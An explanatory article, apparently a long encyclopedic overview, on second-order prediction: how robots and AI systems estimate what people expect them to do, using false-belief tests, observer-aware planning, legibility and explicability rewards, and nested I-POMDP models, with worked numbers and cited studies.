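# Second-order prediction: how an AI can simulate what people expect it to do

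## What it means to predict someone's prediction of you

A second-order prediction is an AI system's estimate of what a person expects that same system to do. Robots, planning programs and conversational assistants can all make such estimates, and researchers study them in robotics, planning theory, game theory and human-computer interaction. The ability to make them is part of what psychologists call theory of mind, which is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and use them to predict their behavior.

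An autonomous car is about to merge into the next lane, where a human driver expects it to stay in its own lane. Parekh, Bramblett and colleagues (2024) start from this example in *Using High-Level Patterns to Estimate How Humans Predict a Robot will Behave*, and point out that if the car can estimate what the driver expects, it can change its behaviour in time to prevent an accident.

Most work on encounters between self-driving cars and human drivers has tried to infer whether the driver is aggressive or cautious, or whether she wants to change lanes, rather than what she expects the car to do. But even if the car correctly infers that she wants to move into its lane, her action still depends on what she expects it to do. She may wait and move in behind the car if she thinks it is accelerating to pass her, or pull in front if she thinks it will stay back. The car therefore needs to know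 more than her goal to prepare for the right manoeuvre.

*Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (Brooks and Szafir, 2019) describes people walking past a robotic arm that is packing a box. They have the same goal, but someone confident that the arm will keep to the box walks close to it, while someone who thinks it might swing elsewhere stays farther away.

### The false-belief tests

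Psychologists test theory of mind with stories about false beliefs, because a child who considers only the facts will get the answer wrong. In a classic version, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and his mother moves it to a drawer. When asked where Maxi will look for it, four- and five-year-olds often correctly say the cupboard.

Josef Perner and Heinz Wimmer added a second layer of belief in 1985. In their story, as Grueneisen (2015) retells it, John and Mary want to buy ice cream in the park. While Mary is at home fetching money, the vendor tells John that he is moving somewhere else. The vendor then runs into Mary and tells her too, without John knowing. Children are asked where John thinks Mary thinks the vendor is. The correct answer is the park, because John has no reason to think Mary knows about the move. Children can answer correctly from about the age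 of six. Experimenters have to make sure that a wrong answer does not come from losing track of the story, so *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Moral Judgment*, which used a version of it, put the second-order question only to children who had first passed questions about memory and reality.

A wrong answer to a second-order question can be hard to interpret. In a story from *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, Ayla moves some chocolate from a drawer to a toy box and doesn't notice Murat watching through the window. Children are asked where Ayla thinks Murat will look, and the correct answer is the drawer. A child who answers "toy box" might be reporting where the chocolate is or where Murat will really look, since both are the toy box. The study attributes five-year-olds' errors to a first-order strategy, in which they work out what Murat believes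 but leave out what Ayla thinks he believes.

Unlike the child hearing these stories, the merging car is part of the situation it has to reason about. It is in Murat's position and has to work out what Ayla expects Murat to do.

### Three quantities and two errors

The AI's policy, π, is the rule, possibly random, it uses to choose an action in each situation, so π(merge) is the probability that the car merges here. The human expectation, h, is the set of probabilities the person assigns to the AI's possible actions. The estimated expectation, ĥ (read "h-hat"), is the AI's estimate of h and the output of second-order prediction. In the set-up of Parekh and colleagues, the robot has access to π and the person to h, but neither has access to the other's.

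The person can be wrong about the AI (h differs from π), and the AI can be wrong about what the person expects (ĥ differs from h). Either error can occur without the other, as these made-up numbers for the merging car show.

| Car's policy, π(merge) | Driver's expectation, h(merge) | Car's estimate, ĥ(merge) | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | The driver leaves room and the merge goes smoothly |
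| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 | The driver is wrong, but the car can signal or wait |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.90 | The car merges in front of a driver who has left no room |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | The car holds back for no reason |

The car can't easily detect the collision case because it can compare only π with ĥ, and these are 0.95 and 0.90, the same values as when everybody is right. To check ĥ, it needs some evidence about the driver herself. The policy may not be a firm reference point either, since a language model's forecast of its own behaviour can differ from what it then does. Also, few drivers have an expectation as exact as 0.10. Parekh and colleagues assume that people predict in coarse patterns such as "merging" or "staying in lane", and train their model accordingly.

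Both errors occur in a short piece of fiction in *Expedient Assistance and Consequential Misunderstanding*, by Weisz, Muller and colleagues at IBM (2024). An employee asks her company's human-resources chatbot for help with a request about a programme whose initials are FML. The chatbot is actually a series of separate bots, each with its own partial record of her. One bot interprets FML as a kind of leave and signs her up for disability leave, after which a security bot orders her out of the building. She was wrong about the system because she expected a single service that would remember what she had told it. None of the bots predicted that she would expect this, so none warned her.

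### How authors count orders

The meaning of "second-order" varies in this literature. Brooks and Szafir discuss a storytelling robot that estimates whether a child believes the robot is listening. They class this as first-order because the child's belief concerns a fact, like a belief about where the chocolate is. They reserve "second-order" for an estimate of how a person models the robot as an agent, with intentions or a way of choosing its moves.

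*Cognitive Architecture for Mutual Modelling* (Jacq, Johal and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes first-order from second-order agents by whose model they belong to. For its robot, which children teach to write, the child is a first-order agent and the "robot-perceived-by-the-child" is a second-order agent. By this distinction, the child's belief that the robot is listening would seem to count as second-order.

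What counts as zeroth-order can also vary. *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) studies an AI learner with a human teacher. Its zeroth-order learner has beliefs only about the rule it is learning. A first-order learner would also model what the teacher believes the rule to be, but the teacher always knows the rule, so this changes nothing in this task. The second-order learner models what the teacher thinks the learner knows.

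An estimate of h counts as second-order under all of these conventions, because a policy produces the robot's actions and a person who predicts an action has at least a rough model of that policy. The person doesn't have to believe the machine has a mind. In Brooks and Szafir's model, the human's picture of the robot is a mapping from situations to moves. The conventions differ over beliefs about the robot's current state, so two studies that both report "second-order" results may have measured rather different things.

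### Questions that are easy to confuse with it

Predicting what the driver will do is a first-order prediction. It estimates another agent's behaviour, wants or beliefs without considering what that agent thinks of the estimator. An estimate of h can improve this prediction, as it did with the lane-changing driver, but h doesn't determine what the driver will do. A driver may expect the car to merge and still refuse to make room.

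Predicting what a person would approve of is also different from predicting what they expect. An approval-directed agent, one proposal in AI safety, estimates how highly an overseer would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. That rating is a considered judgement of the action's merit, whereas h is the person's current forecast of what the AI will do, based on whatever they have noticed. Someone whose delivery robot blocks the doorway every morning expects it to do so tomorrow, but would give the action a terrible rating. A driver who has not seen the stalled lorry ahead does not expect the car to merge, but would approve of the merge if she had seen the lorry. An AI that used approval to estimate expectation would predict the wrong expectation in both cases.

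Self-prediction is the AI's forecast of its own behaviour. Using it as ĥ assumes that people expect the AI to do what it expects itself to do. This assumption is false for the driver who expects the car to stay in its lane when the AI expects the car to leave it.

### What people want the ability for

The most obvious use of second-order prediction is coordination. Two drivers can share a road more easily if each has some idea of what the other expects them to do. A closely related use is avoiding surprise. A robot that can tell when its next move will startle someone can choose another move or warn them. A third use, which a recent experiment examined, is correcting misunderstandings.

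Callaghan and colleagues asked people to teach a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards into two bins, one card at a time, and to stop once they were sure it had learned the rule. The second-order learner kept an estimate of what the teacher thought it had learned. When that estimate differed from what it had actually learned, it told the teacher. For example, it might say that the teacher seemed to want it to know the rule was about shape, but that the rule could still be about fill. Two baseline learners could not give this feedback. To keep the amount of information comparable, the researchers had them make two statements about their own uncertainty instead, one learner at the moments when the second-order learner would have given feedback and the other at random moments.

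In an analysis of 30 participants, teachers picked more informative cards after the second-order learner's two-part feedback than after either baseline's. They also rated its feedback as more useful, at 3.62 on average against 3.14 for both baselines. But they were no more confident in it, and they did not finish sessions faster. Many wrote that the learners were equally easy to teach or impossible to tell apart. The task was small, and the outcome measures cover how the feedback affected teaching, but not how closely the learner's estimate matched what each teacher believed.

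Mutual theory of mind is a broader research programme in which both the user and the AI do such modelling. Wang, Saha and colleagues (2021) brought the idea to human-computer interaction in *Towards Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Interaction*, and Wang and Goel (2022) described it as a cycle in *Mutual Theory of Mind for Human-AI Communication*. The AI interprets the user, the user infers that interpretation from the AI's response, and the AI revises it based on the user's reaction. The interpretations can nest, up to "my interpretation of your interpretation of my mind."

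To see whether an AI could build the nested part, Wang and colleagues put a virtual teaching assistant on the discussion forum of an online class of about 376 students for ten weeks. Every two weeks they asked students how human-like, intelligent and likeable they found it, then tried to predict the answers from the wording of students' questions to it. Wordier questions went with lower ratings, and more readable, positive and varied ones with higher ratings. So how people write to an AI partly reflects their opinion of it. But likeability is different from h, because a student can like the assistant without knowing whether it will answer a question about deadlines.

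Ashktorab, Bouneffouf and colleagues use a stricter definition in *Bridging the Gap*. Each party must hold an explicit model of the other, with both first-order and second-order content, and must be able to see and update the other's model. They argue that first-order models alone are not enough. Research under the same name does not always meet this definition. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) simulated 23,400 conversations between language models playing users and assistants, and labelled messages by who attributes a mental state to whom. About 34% of the simulated users' messages attributed a mind to the assistant. None of the four labels singles out an assistant's estimate of what the user thinks of it, which second-order prediction needs. A related proposal, *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), would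 have the AI model the user to help the user build an accurate model of the AI.

*When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (2025) argues that good collaboration depends on people and systems adapting to each other, and that pretending an AI has a theory of mind may even hinder it. An experiment with 68 people gives this some support. Zhang, Wang and Zhang (2024) found that giving a language-model agent theory-of-mind abilities did not significantly improve team performance, although people felt better understood. The objection seems strongest against treating a pass on a false-belief test as proof that an AI is a good teammate. It applies less to ĥ, which is only an estimate of some probabilities, so its accuracy doesn't depend on one's view of machine understanding.

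### Updating an estimate with Bayes' rule

Theories of how people understand one another's minds suggest ways a machine could arrive at ĥ. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) reviews the main ones, including theory-theory and simulation theory. In theory-theory, people hold something like a scientific theory of minds and test hypotheses against experience. In simulation theory, they run their own reasoning using the other person's beliefs and desires. Cuzzolin proposes that a machine with no evidence about a person should begin by simulating and keep revising its model as it gains experience.

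Bayes' rule is the usual way to revise probabilities. It multiplies the probability each possibility had beforehand by how often that possibility would produce what was just observed, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Jacq and colleagues apply this to a robot that points at an object. A child who understands the gesture will usually look at the object. If the child looks at the robot's hand instead, the probability that the child understood falls, and the robot can respond by exaggerating the gesture.

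The driver can reason about the merging car in the same way. Say she initially gives it a 10% chance of merging, then sees it drift towards the lane marking. Suppose that merging cars drift like this 80% of the time and lane-keeping cars 5% of the time. The products are 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08 for merging and 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045 for staying, which add up to 0.125. Her new estimate of the chance that the car will merge is 0.08 / 0.125 = 64%.

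An autonomous car can run this calculation itself and use 0.64 as its ĥ. Brooks and Szafir call such a model open-loop because it works forward from what the person has presumably seen, without checking the result against what she does. The model requires her starting belief and what she observed as inputs. If she was looking in her mirror during the drift, h is still 0.10 and the car's estimate is too high.

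## Calculating what a rational observer would expect

The driver's calculation used two given numbers, the rates at which merging cars and lane-keeping cars drift towards the lane marking. An AI that runs the calculation on her behalf has to get such numbers from somewhere. It usually gets them by combining a planning program with the assumption that people expect an agent to pursue its goal efficiently, which psychologists call the principle of rational action. If the AI can work out what an efficient agent would do under each goal, it can estimate how strongly each of its own actions is evidence for each goal.

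The standard calculation goes as follows:

1. List the goals, or other characteristics, that the observer might attribute to the AI.
2. For each one, solve the planning problem of an agent that has that goal.
3. Turn each solution into a policy that mostly picks good actions but sometimes errs.
4. After every action the observer sees, update her probabilities for the goals with Bayes' rule.

### Markov decision processes with an observer

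A Markov decision process, or MDP, describes a planning problem in which actions can have uncertain results. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the reward R(s, a, s′) for that transition. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

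*Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) uses simple mazes as examples. The agent can move up, down, left or right. It receives a penalty of 0.01 for each move and 1 for bumping into a wall, and the episode ends when it reaches its goal.

Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards. V(s) is that total for an agent that starts in s and acts optimally. Q(s, a) is the total for an agent that first takes action a and acts optimally afterwards:

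Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)], summed over the possible next states s′

A computer can start from a guess and apply this equation repeatedly, each time setting V(s) to the largest Q(s, a), until the values converge. The observer calculation uses the Q-values because they include a value for every action, even those an optimal agent would never take.

*A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2021) adds an observer to the Markov decision process (MDP). The observer-aware MDP, or OAMDP, keeps the states, actions, transitions and discount factor. It adds a set of types, which are the goals, intentions or capabilities the observer might attribute to the agent, and a function that gives the observer's probability for each type based on the history so far. The agent's reward can then depend on what the observer believes.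 The agent has to assume what these beliefs are, since nobody has measured them.

### The noisy-rational model

An observer who expected perfect play could make nothing of a clumsy move, because the move would have probability zero under every goal. The noisy-rational model allows for errors and makes costly errors rarer than cheap ones. For an agent of type θ in state s, the probability of action a is

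P(a | s, θ) = exp(Q(s, a | θ) / τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′ | θ) / τ), summed over all available actions a′

This is the softmax formula, and τ is its temperature. With τ near zero the agent almost always takes the best action, and with a very high τ it acts almost at random. Some authors write β for 1/τ and call it the level of rationality.

The effect of a temperature depends on the size of the rewards. Lepers and colleagues set τ to 0.01 in mazes where a move costs 0.01. A step directly away from the goal wastes two moves, or about 0.02, so it is about seven times (e²) less likely than a step towards the goal. The chance of walking into a wall is practically zero.

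The cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed this combination of softmax and Bayes' rule as a model of how people infer goals from movement. Baker and his colleagues found, as Miura and Zilberstein note, that people's ratings of possible goals correlated well with the calculated probabilities. The probabilities could still be too extreme or not extreme enough, which could lead an AI to misjudge whether it has made itself clear.

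Suppose a robot is heading for A or B, and the observer initially gives each a probability of 1/2. The AI's model gives a left step a probability of 0.8 if the robot is heading for A and 0.2 if it is heading for B. As with the merging car, Bayes' rule gives the simulated observer's updated belief in A, which is 0.80 after one left step. Starting from that belief, a second left step raises it to 0.94.

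The real person may treat a left step as weaker evidence than the AI assumes. Suppose she gives it probability 0.6 under A and 0.4 under B. Then her belief in A is 0.60 after one step and 0.69 after two. The AI thinks she is almost certain of its goal, while she still gives B a probability of about 0.3. She would need seven left steps to become as confident as the AI thinks she is after two.

The AI and the person can agree about the map, the goals and the value of every move and still assign probabilities this far apart. With the same Q-values, multiplying the temperature by about 3.4 changes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4. The temperature represents how error-prone she thinks the robot is, so misjudging that is enough to produce the gap.

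ĥ concerns actions, so the AI must convert the observer's supposed belief about goals into a prediction about actions. It averages the noisy policies for the different goals, weighting each by the observer's supposed belief in that goal. After two left steps, this gives ĥ(left) = 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.76. The same calculation with the person's own numbers gives h(left) = 0.54.

| Left steps so far | Simulated belief in A | Person's belief in A | AI's estimate ĥ(left) | Person's expectation h(left) |
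|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.54 |

Types can also represent whether an agent is aware of something, rather than where it is going. In another example from Miura and Zilberstein, a car approaches a crosswalk while a pedestrian wonders whether it is aware of him. An aware car counts a collision as a loss of 1,000, and an unaware car leaves the collision out of its plans. A car that acts to make its awareness clear starts braking immediately and comes to a complete stop. In another version, the pedestrian is far enough from the crosswalk that the car doesn't need to slow down, and the car shows this by accelerating, which would make little sense if it were about to have to stop.

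### Legible, explicable and predictable behaviour

Once an AI can calculate the observer's belief, it can choose actions for their effect on that belief. Lepers and colleagues define a reward for each of three aims, and take those for legibility and explicability from Miura and Zilberstein.

- Legible behaviour lets an observer infer the agent's goal quickly. The reward is minus the Euclidean distance between her belief and the ideal belief, which puts probability 1 on the true goal. In the example with A and B, the distance is 0.28 when she believes A at 0.80 and 0.08 when she believes it at 0.94.
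- Explicable behaviour fits what the observer thinks the agent would sensibly do. The planner adds an imaginary type that moves at random, and the reward is minus the probability that the observer gives to this type. The agent loses nothing if she can't tell which goal it has, as long as it seems to have one.
- Predictable behaviour is behaviour whose next steps the observer can guess. At every step she bets on the action she considers most probable, choosing at random between ties, and the reward is minus the probability that her bet fails. It is 0 if she is sure to guess right, −1 if she is sure to guess wrong, and −1/2 if the agent takes one of two tied actions. In a variant, she bets on the next state.

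At a made-up junction, a robot with the same goal can act differently under each reward. The robot is going to ward A, but the observer thinks it may be going to A or B. It can cross an open hall, take a narrow corridor, or follow the left or right wall. The hall and the corridor are sensible routes to either ward. Following the left wall is a detour that makes a little sense for A and almost none for B. For explicability, the observer initially assigns a probability of 45% to each ward and 10% to the random type. For legibility, she assigns 50% to each ward.

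| First move | Probability under A | Probability under B | Probability if random | Belief in A afterwards | Belief that it moves at random | Predictability reward for the trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 50% | 5.5% | −2 |
| Corridor | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 50% | 6.5% | −1 |
| Left wall | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 83% | 32% | −3 |
| Right wall | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 17% | 32% | −3 |

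The last column is based on the assumptions that crossing the hall takes three more steps, with three equally likely moves at each, and that both walls lead back into the hall. The observer first guesses the hall, so any other first move counts as one wrong guess. She then guesses every step in the corridor correctly, but in the hall she is wrong two times out of three, which adds two wrong guesses on average over the three steps.

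If we judge robots by their first move, a legible one follows the left wall and an explicable one crosses the hall. A predictable robot surprises the observer by taking the corridor, but none of its later moves are surprising.

Legibility and explicability also conflict in one of Miura and Zilberstein's mazes. Their legible agent starts with a detour to the south, because a southward step is more likely under its true goal (a probability of about 0.08) than under the other (0.05). But the detour also makes the agent look more like one that moves at random. An explicable agent heads straight for the goal, and an agent rewarded for both takes a smaller detour.

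An inaccurate observer model also affects some rewards more than others. In the example with A and B, the AI overestimates how strongly the person expects a third left step, at 0.76 instead of 0.54. The predictability reward stays the same because she considers left the most likely action at either value. The legibility reward changes because the AI calculates a distance of 0.08 from the ideal belief, when the real distance is 0.44. An AI can therefore use a cruder model if it only needs to know which action a person thinks most likely, and not how sure she is.

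### Testing legibility on people

Much of this work builds on a distinction from *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013). Motion is legible if it helps an observer infer the robot's goal, and predictable if it matches the movement she expects when she already knows the goal. This sense of "predictable" is close to what Lepers and colleagues call "explicable", which makes the two literatures easy to misread.

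In *Explicability?* (2018), Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues tried to clarify the vocabulary with a taxonomy that Lepers and colleagues build on. Under this taxonomy, a plan can be explicable but unpredictable, for example when several plans look equally sensible and the observer can't tell which one the agent will follow.

The mathematics appears in full in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, by Dragan and Srinivasa (2014). Their observer expects the robot to keep some cost low, such as the length of its path. She judges each goal by how much of a detour the movement so far would be on the way there:

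detour(G) = cost so far + cheapest cost from here to G − cheapest cost from the start to G

P(G | movement so far) is proportional to P(G) · exp(−detour(G))

If a movement is a detour of 0.5 on the way to object A and 2.5 on the way to object B, an observer with no prior preference gives A an 88% probability of being the goal. The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal over the whole movement, with more weight on the early part. Dragan and Srinivasa used a program to search for high-scoring movements, and it found paths that swing wide of the other object, although nobody had programmed it to exaggerate. Animators use the same kind of exaggeration.

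They then tested the model on 432 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The participants watched videos of a simple point robot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects that were close together. Each character reached either directly, which the model scored as more predictable, or by swinging out to the side, which it scored as more legible. Some participants imagined and drew the movement they expected, then watched the videos and rated from 1 to 7 how well each one matched. Others watched a single video and stopped it as soon as they knew the goal.

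The direct reach matched people's expectations better than the wide reach, by 0.8 points on average. The wide reach helped people identify the goal, with a mean score of 6.75 against 5.73 for the direct reach. Wrong answers scored zero, and correct answers scored more the earlier they came. Random guessing would have scored 2.5. Both differences were statistically significant, but the type of reach explained only about 2% of the variation in each measure.

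The result for expectations did not hold for HERB. People seemed to expect its wide reach at least as much as its direct one. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people what they thought HERB would do, and got five different answers. One expected it to come in from the side because they thought its hand was so big that it would otherwise knock over the other object. Another expected it to come from the side because a robot would be more careful than a person. The others expected it to move one joint at a time, to grasp the bottle from above, or to push against the other object for support.

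Dragan and Srinivasa concluded that the cost function in their model was not the one people had in mind, and that each person had a different one. This seems more important for second-order prediction than the averages, because a model can be right about which of two movements is clearer to most people and still wrong about what a particular person expects from a particular robot.

They also showed mathematically that, with two goals and the cost they used, the program can always raise its legibility score by exaggerating the movement further, until the path becomes absurd. They therefore capped the movement's cost and tested seven levels of the cap on point-robot videos, using 297 responses. The cap explained about 20% of the variation, a much larger effect than the type of reach had in the earlier experiment. Legibility rose until the cap reached 40 and then levelled off; the highest cap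 was 320.

In a follow-up, 90 participants saw only the first half of the movement. They were more confident about the goal at 40 than at 320, and at 320 they were more inclined to think the robot was going for neither object. The model cannot represent that possibility because "neither" was not on its list of goals.

### When the observer sees less, or has a different map

In an ordinary OAMDP the observer sees every state. Lepers and colleagues drop this assumption in their partially observable version, the PO-OAMDP. The observer might see the robot only when it crosses certain cells, while the robot knows its own position and everything she has seen. The simulated observer now has to estimate where the robot is as well as what it is trying to reach. If b(s) is her present belief that the situation is s, her belief after the next observation o is

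new b(s′) is proportional to Σ P(o | a, s′) · T(s, a, s′) · P(a | s) · b(s), summed over earlier states s and actions a

Here a state includes both the robot's position and its goal, and P(a | s) is the noisy-rational policy. The observer projects her belief forward with that policy, then reweights it by what she saw.

An observer can also learn from not seeing the robot. In one small maze, a legible robot heading for the left goal avoids a visible cell on the way to the middle goal. The observer would expect to see the robot in that cell if it were going to the middle, so she comes to think the middle goal is less likely while the robot is out of sight.

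A larger maze has three goals and a single visible row. The legible robot heading for the left goal appears at the leftmost visible cell. The explicable robot with the same goal crosses the row at a cell consistent with all three goals, then goes to its goal as fast as it can. In another maze, where the observer notices the robot only half the time, the legible robot takes a longer path with more visible cells.

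Some of the optimal plans are strange. The legible robot in the larger maze returns to its visible cell several times before a long hidden stretch, because each appearance strengthens the simulated observer's belief. In a maze of corridors, a robot optimized only to have its next action predicted goes to the wrong place and keeps choosing "down" forever. The observer predicts "down" correctly every time because she thinks the robot is somewhere else. Lepers and colleagues fix this by adding a penalty for every move.

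Their legible plan for the left goal in the larger maze scores −3.59, versus −4.12 for the ordinary optimal route. But the score comes from the same simulated observer that the planner was written to satisfy. A person might find the back-and-forth informative or conclude that the robot is broken, as some of Dragan and Srinivasa's participants seem to have begun to do when their robot's movements were too exaggerated.

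Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, argue that legible planning needs a second-order theory of mind because the observer's model of the robot can differ from the robot's own model of the task. The robot therefore has to judge its plan using the observer's model.

In one example, a scout robot searches a building filled with toxic gas while a commander follows its position on a screen. The robot's sensors detect obstacles, but the commander's map shows none. The robot assumes that she considers every room a possible destination and believes the robot can move freely. It then looks for the plan that, on her map, best distinguishes its real destination from the others, even though this plan takes it over some of the real obstacles and is less efficient than the optimal route.

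Chakraborti and colleagues give a similar example, in which a robot takes a roundabout path because its protruding arm might hit a wall. An observer who doesn't know about this constraint sees a needlessly long route. A robot that calculated her expectations from its own constraints would wrongly conclude that the route looked sensible to her.

Persiani and Hellström tested their method on nine standard planning problems, each with four candidate goals. An existing planner generated up to 200 different plans for the true goal, and the method picked the most legible one, with an optional penalty for length. In the block-stacking problem, with no penalty, the chosen plan was 2.4 times as legible as the shortest plan by their measure, but more than six times as long. On a grid problem, plans that were 35% longer were only 3% more legible. With a mild penalty, the chosen plans averaged 16% more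 legible and 36% longer across all the problems. Persiani and Hellström simulated observers who missed parts of the plan, and left tests with real people to future work.

### How hard the calculation is

Estimating what the observer believes takes relatively little computation when she sees everything. The AI solves one ordinary MDP for each goal, then does one multiplication per goal at every step. Planning actions to change her belief is much harder, because the reward depends on everything she has seen and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

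Miura and Zilberstein proved that deciding whether some plan of limited length reaches a given score is PSPACE-complete when the observer uses Bayes' rule. This makes it as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. The problem is NP-hard even when nothing happens by chance and policies depend only on the current state, so there is probably no fast method that always works. Lepers and colleagues showed that the partially observable version is also PSPACE-complete.

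Miura and Zilberstein's exact search failed to solve some of their maze and crosswalk problems within the limits of one hour and two gigabytes of memory. An approximate method that samples possible futures improved on the ordinary optimal policy in every problem except one, where the ordinary policy was already the best. In *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (2024), Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein instead divide the observer's possible beliefs into a regular grid and plan over the grid points.

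Another solution is to simplify the reward. The policy-legible MDP framework scores each action by how well that action alone reveals the goal, so the observer needs only the current state and action, not the history. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) extends this framework to teams.

The Q-values in the noisy-rational model come from optimal planning, so the AI treats the observer as someone who knows how good every move is. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that almost all the work they reviewed assumes perfectly rational observers. That assumption is plausible for a hand reaching across a table, where people can see which path is shorter, but much less plausible for the logistics problems that Persiani and Hellström used, where the best plan averages 31 steps. Few people watching the first five steps could say how far they depart from the best plan for each possible goal. A higher temperature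 makes the simulated observer less certain, but it doesn't reproduce the particular misconceptions that a person would have. One possible remedy is to learn the observer model from people's actual predictions.

### Why the method is open-loop

Miura and Zilberstein derive the OAMDP by making five assumptions that simplify a more general model called an I-POMDP, in which agents keep uncertain beliefs about one another's models. Lepers and colleagues relax the assumption that the observer sees everything. Two of the other assumptions, that the observer cannot act and that the agent already knows how the observer forms beliefs, make the method open-loop.

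Miura and Zilberstein prove that, under these assumptions, the agent remains certain of the observer's state of mind at every step. They acknowledge that their pedestrian is not strictly a passive observer, since he may react to the car, but they consider the assumption reasonable for planning because the car is the one that has to adapt.

That certainty causes a problem in the example with A and B. Suppose that after two left steps the person walks over to B to meet the robot. This is good evidence that she doesn't give A a probability of 0.94, but the calculation can't use it. The next left step would still raise the estimate to 0.98.

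The simulated observer also assumes that the robot only wants to reach A or B, and never considers that it may want her to know which. A real person may realize after a few exaggerated movements that the robot is signaling to her, and then read the next one differently. Miura and Zilberstein raise the problem for agents that hide their goals, since an observer who suspects a trick may infer the opposite of what the movement suggests.

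Persiani and Hellström consider it an advantage that the rescue commander never has to mark up her map or tell the robot what she is thinking. Once the robot has a model of her, it can plan legibly without further input. But if someone in the building tells her about the obstacles, the robot will keep choosing routes as if she still thought the floor was clear.

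## How deep the recursion goes and whether it settles

The simulated observers described so far only work out what the AI is trying to do. A real driver may also think about what the car expects from her. If she expects it to merge because she believes it is counting on her to slow down, the car can't estimate h without estimating that belief too. Her belief may in turn depend on what she thinks the car thinks she expects, and this recursion has no natural stopping point. An AI can stop at a chosen depth, or it can look for expectations that stay correct when everyone acts on them.

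### Models inside models

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is an MDP whose state the agent can't see directly. The agent gets unreliable observations and keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi extended this to several agents in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, which first appeared in 2005. In their interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP, a state includes models of the other agents as well as the physical situation. If agent i faces one other agent, j, the interactive states for i at level l are

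IS(i, l) = S × M(j, l − 1)

S is the set of physical states, and M(j, l − 1) is the set of models that might be true of j. Each model contains j's belief, what j can do, what it can observe and what it wants. Because j's belief also covers interactive states, it can contain models of i at level l − 2, and so on down to level 0. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats other agents' actions as noise.

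A car at level 2 can model a driver at level 1, who models the car at level 0. This is enough for a second-order prediction if she thinks the car plans without considering her. If she believes the car models her, she is at level 2, and the car must be at level 3 to make that prediction.

Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, explain the model with a game. Two agents face two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. The reward is 10 for opening the prize door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening. Growls come from the tiger's side 85% of the time. If an agent initially thinks both doors are equally likely to hide the tiger, then after one growl from the left it should assign a probability of 0.85 to the tiger being there. Opening the right door would then give an average reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15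 × 100 = −6.5, so it is better to listen again. A second growl from the left raises the probability to 0.97 and the average reward for opening the right door to about 6.7.

The other agent matters because the tiger moves to a random door whenever an agent opens one, so earlier growls no longer indicate where it is. Agent i therefore needs to predict whether j is about to open a door, which depends on what j has heard. Agent i can't hear the growls that j hears, but it hears a creak, which is 90% reliable, when j opens a door.

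To update its belief, i considers each possible model of j and calculates what j would do, what j might then hear, and how j's belief would change. If j has a model of i, j's update includes an update about i, which the program also has to run.

The number of possible beliefs grows very quickly with each level. At level 0, i's belief about the tiger is a single number, such as a 0.7 probability that it is behind the left door. At level 1, i needs two curves, one for each position of the tiger, showing how likely each of j's possible numbers is. At level 2, i needs a probability distribution over j's possible pairs of curves.

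Suppose we make this manageable by rounding every probability to the nearest tenth. There are then 11 possible beliefs at level 0. A level-1 belief divides its probability among 22 combinations, since each of the two tiger positions can be paired with any of j's 11 possible beliefs. There are 44,352,165 ways to divide it in tenths, so a level-2 belief has to cover about 89 million combinations. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz prove that without rounding, no computable belief at level 2 or above can assign a probability to everything the other agent might believe.

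In practice, programs consider only some of the possible models. If there are at most M of them at each level, an agent at level l has to solve on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs, according to *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*. With ten models per level, that is about 100 POMDPs at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3.

Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz instead use random samples, called particles, concentrated on the more probable beliefs. This saves a lot of computation, but they draw the same number of particles at every level, so the total number still grows exponentially with depth. More agents also make the problem harder. *Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (2015) describes an earlier method that found good plans for an agent dealing with four others when the problem had no special structure to exploit.

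Callaghan and colleagues avoid most of this computation in their card-sorting experiment. Their learner uses an I-POMDP to track what the teacher thinks it knows, but does not solve the I-POMDP to find a long-term plan. Brooks and Szafir use a simplified I-POMDP to infer people's expectations from their movements, and end the recursion at the person's mental model of the robot.

### Nested beliefs without probabilities

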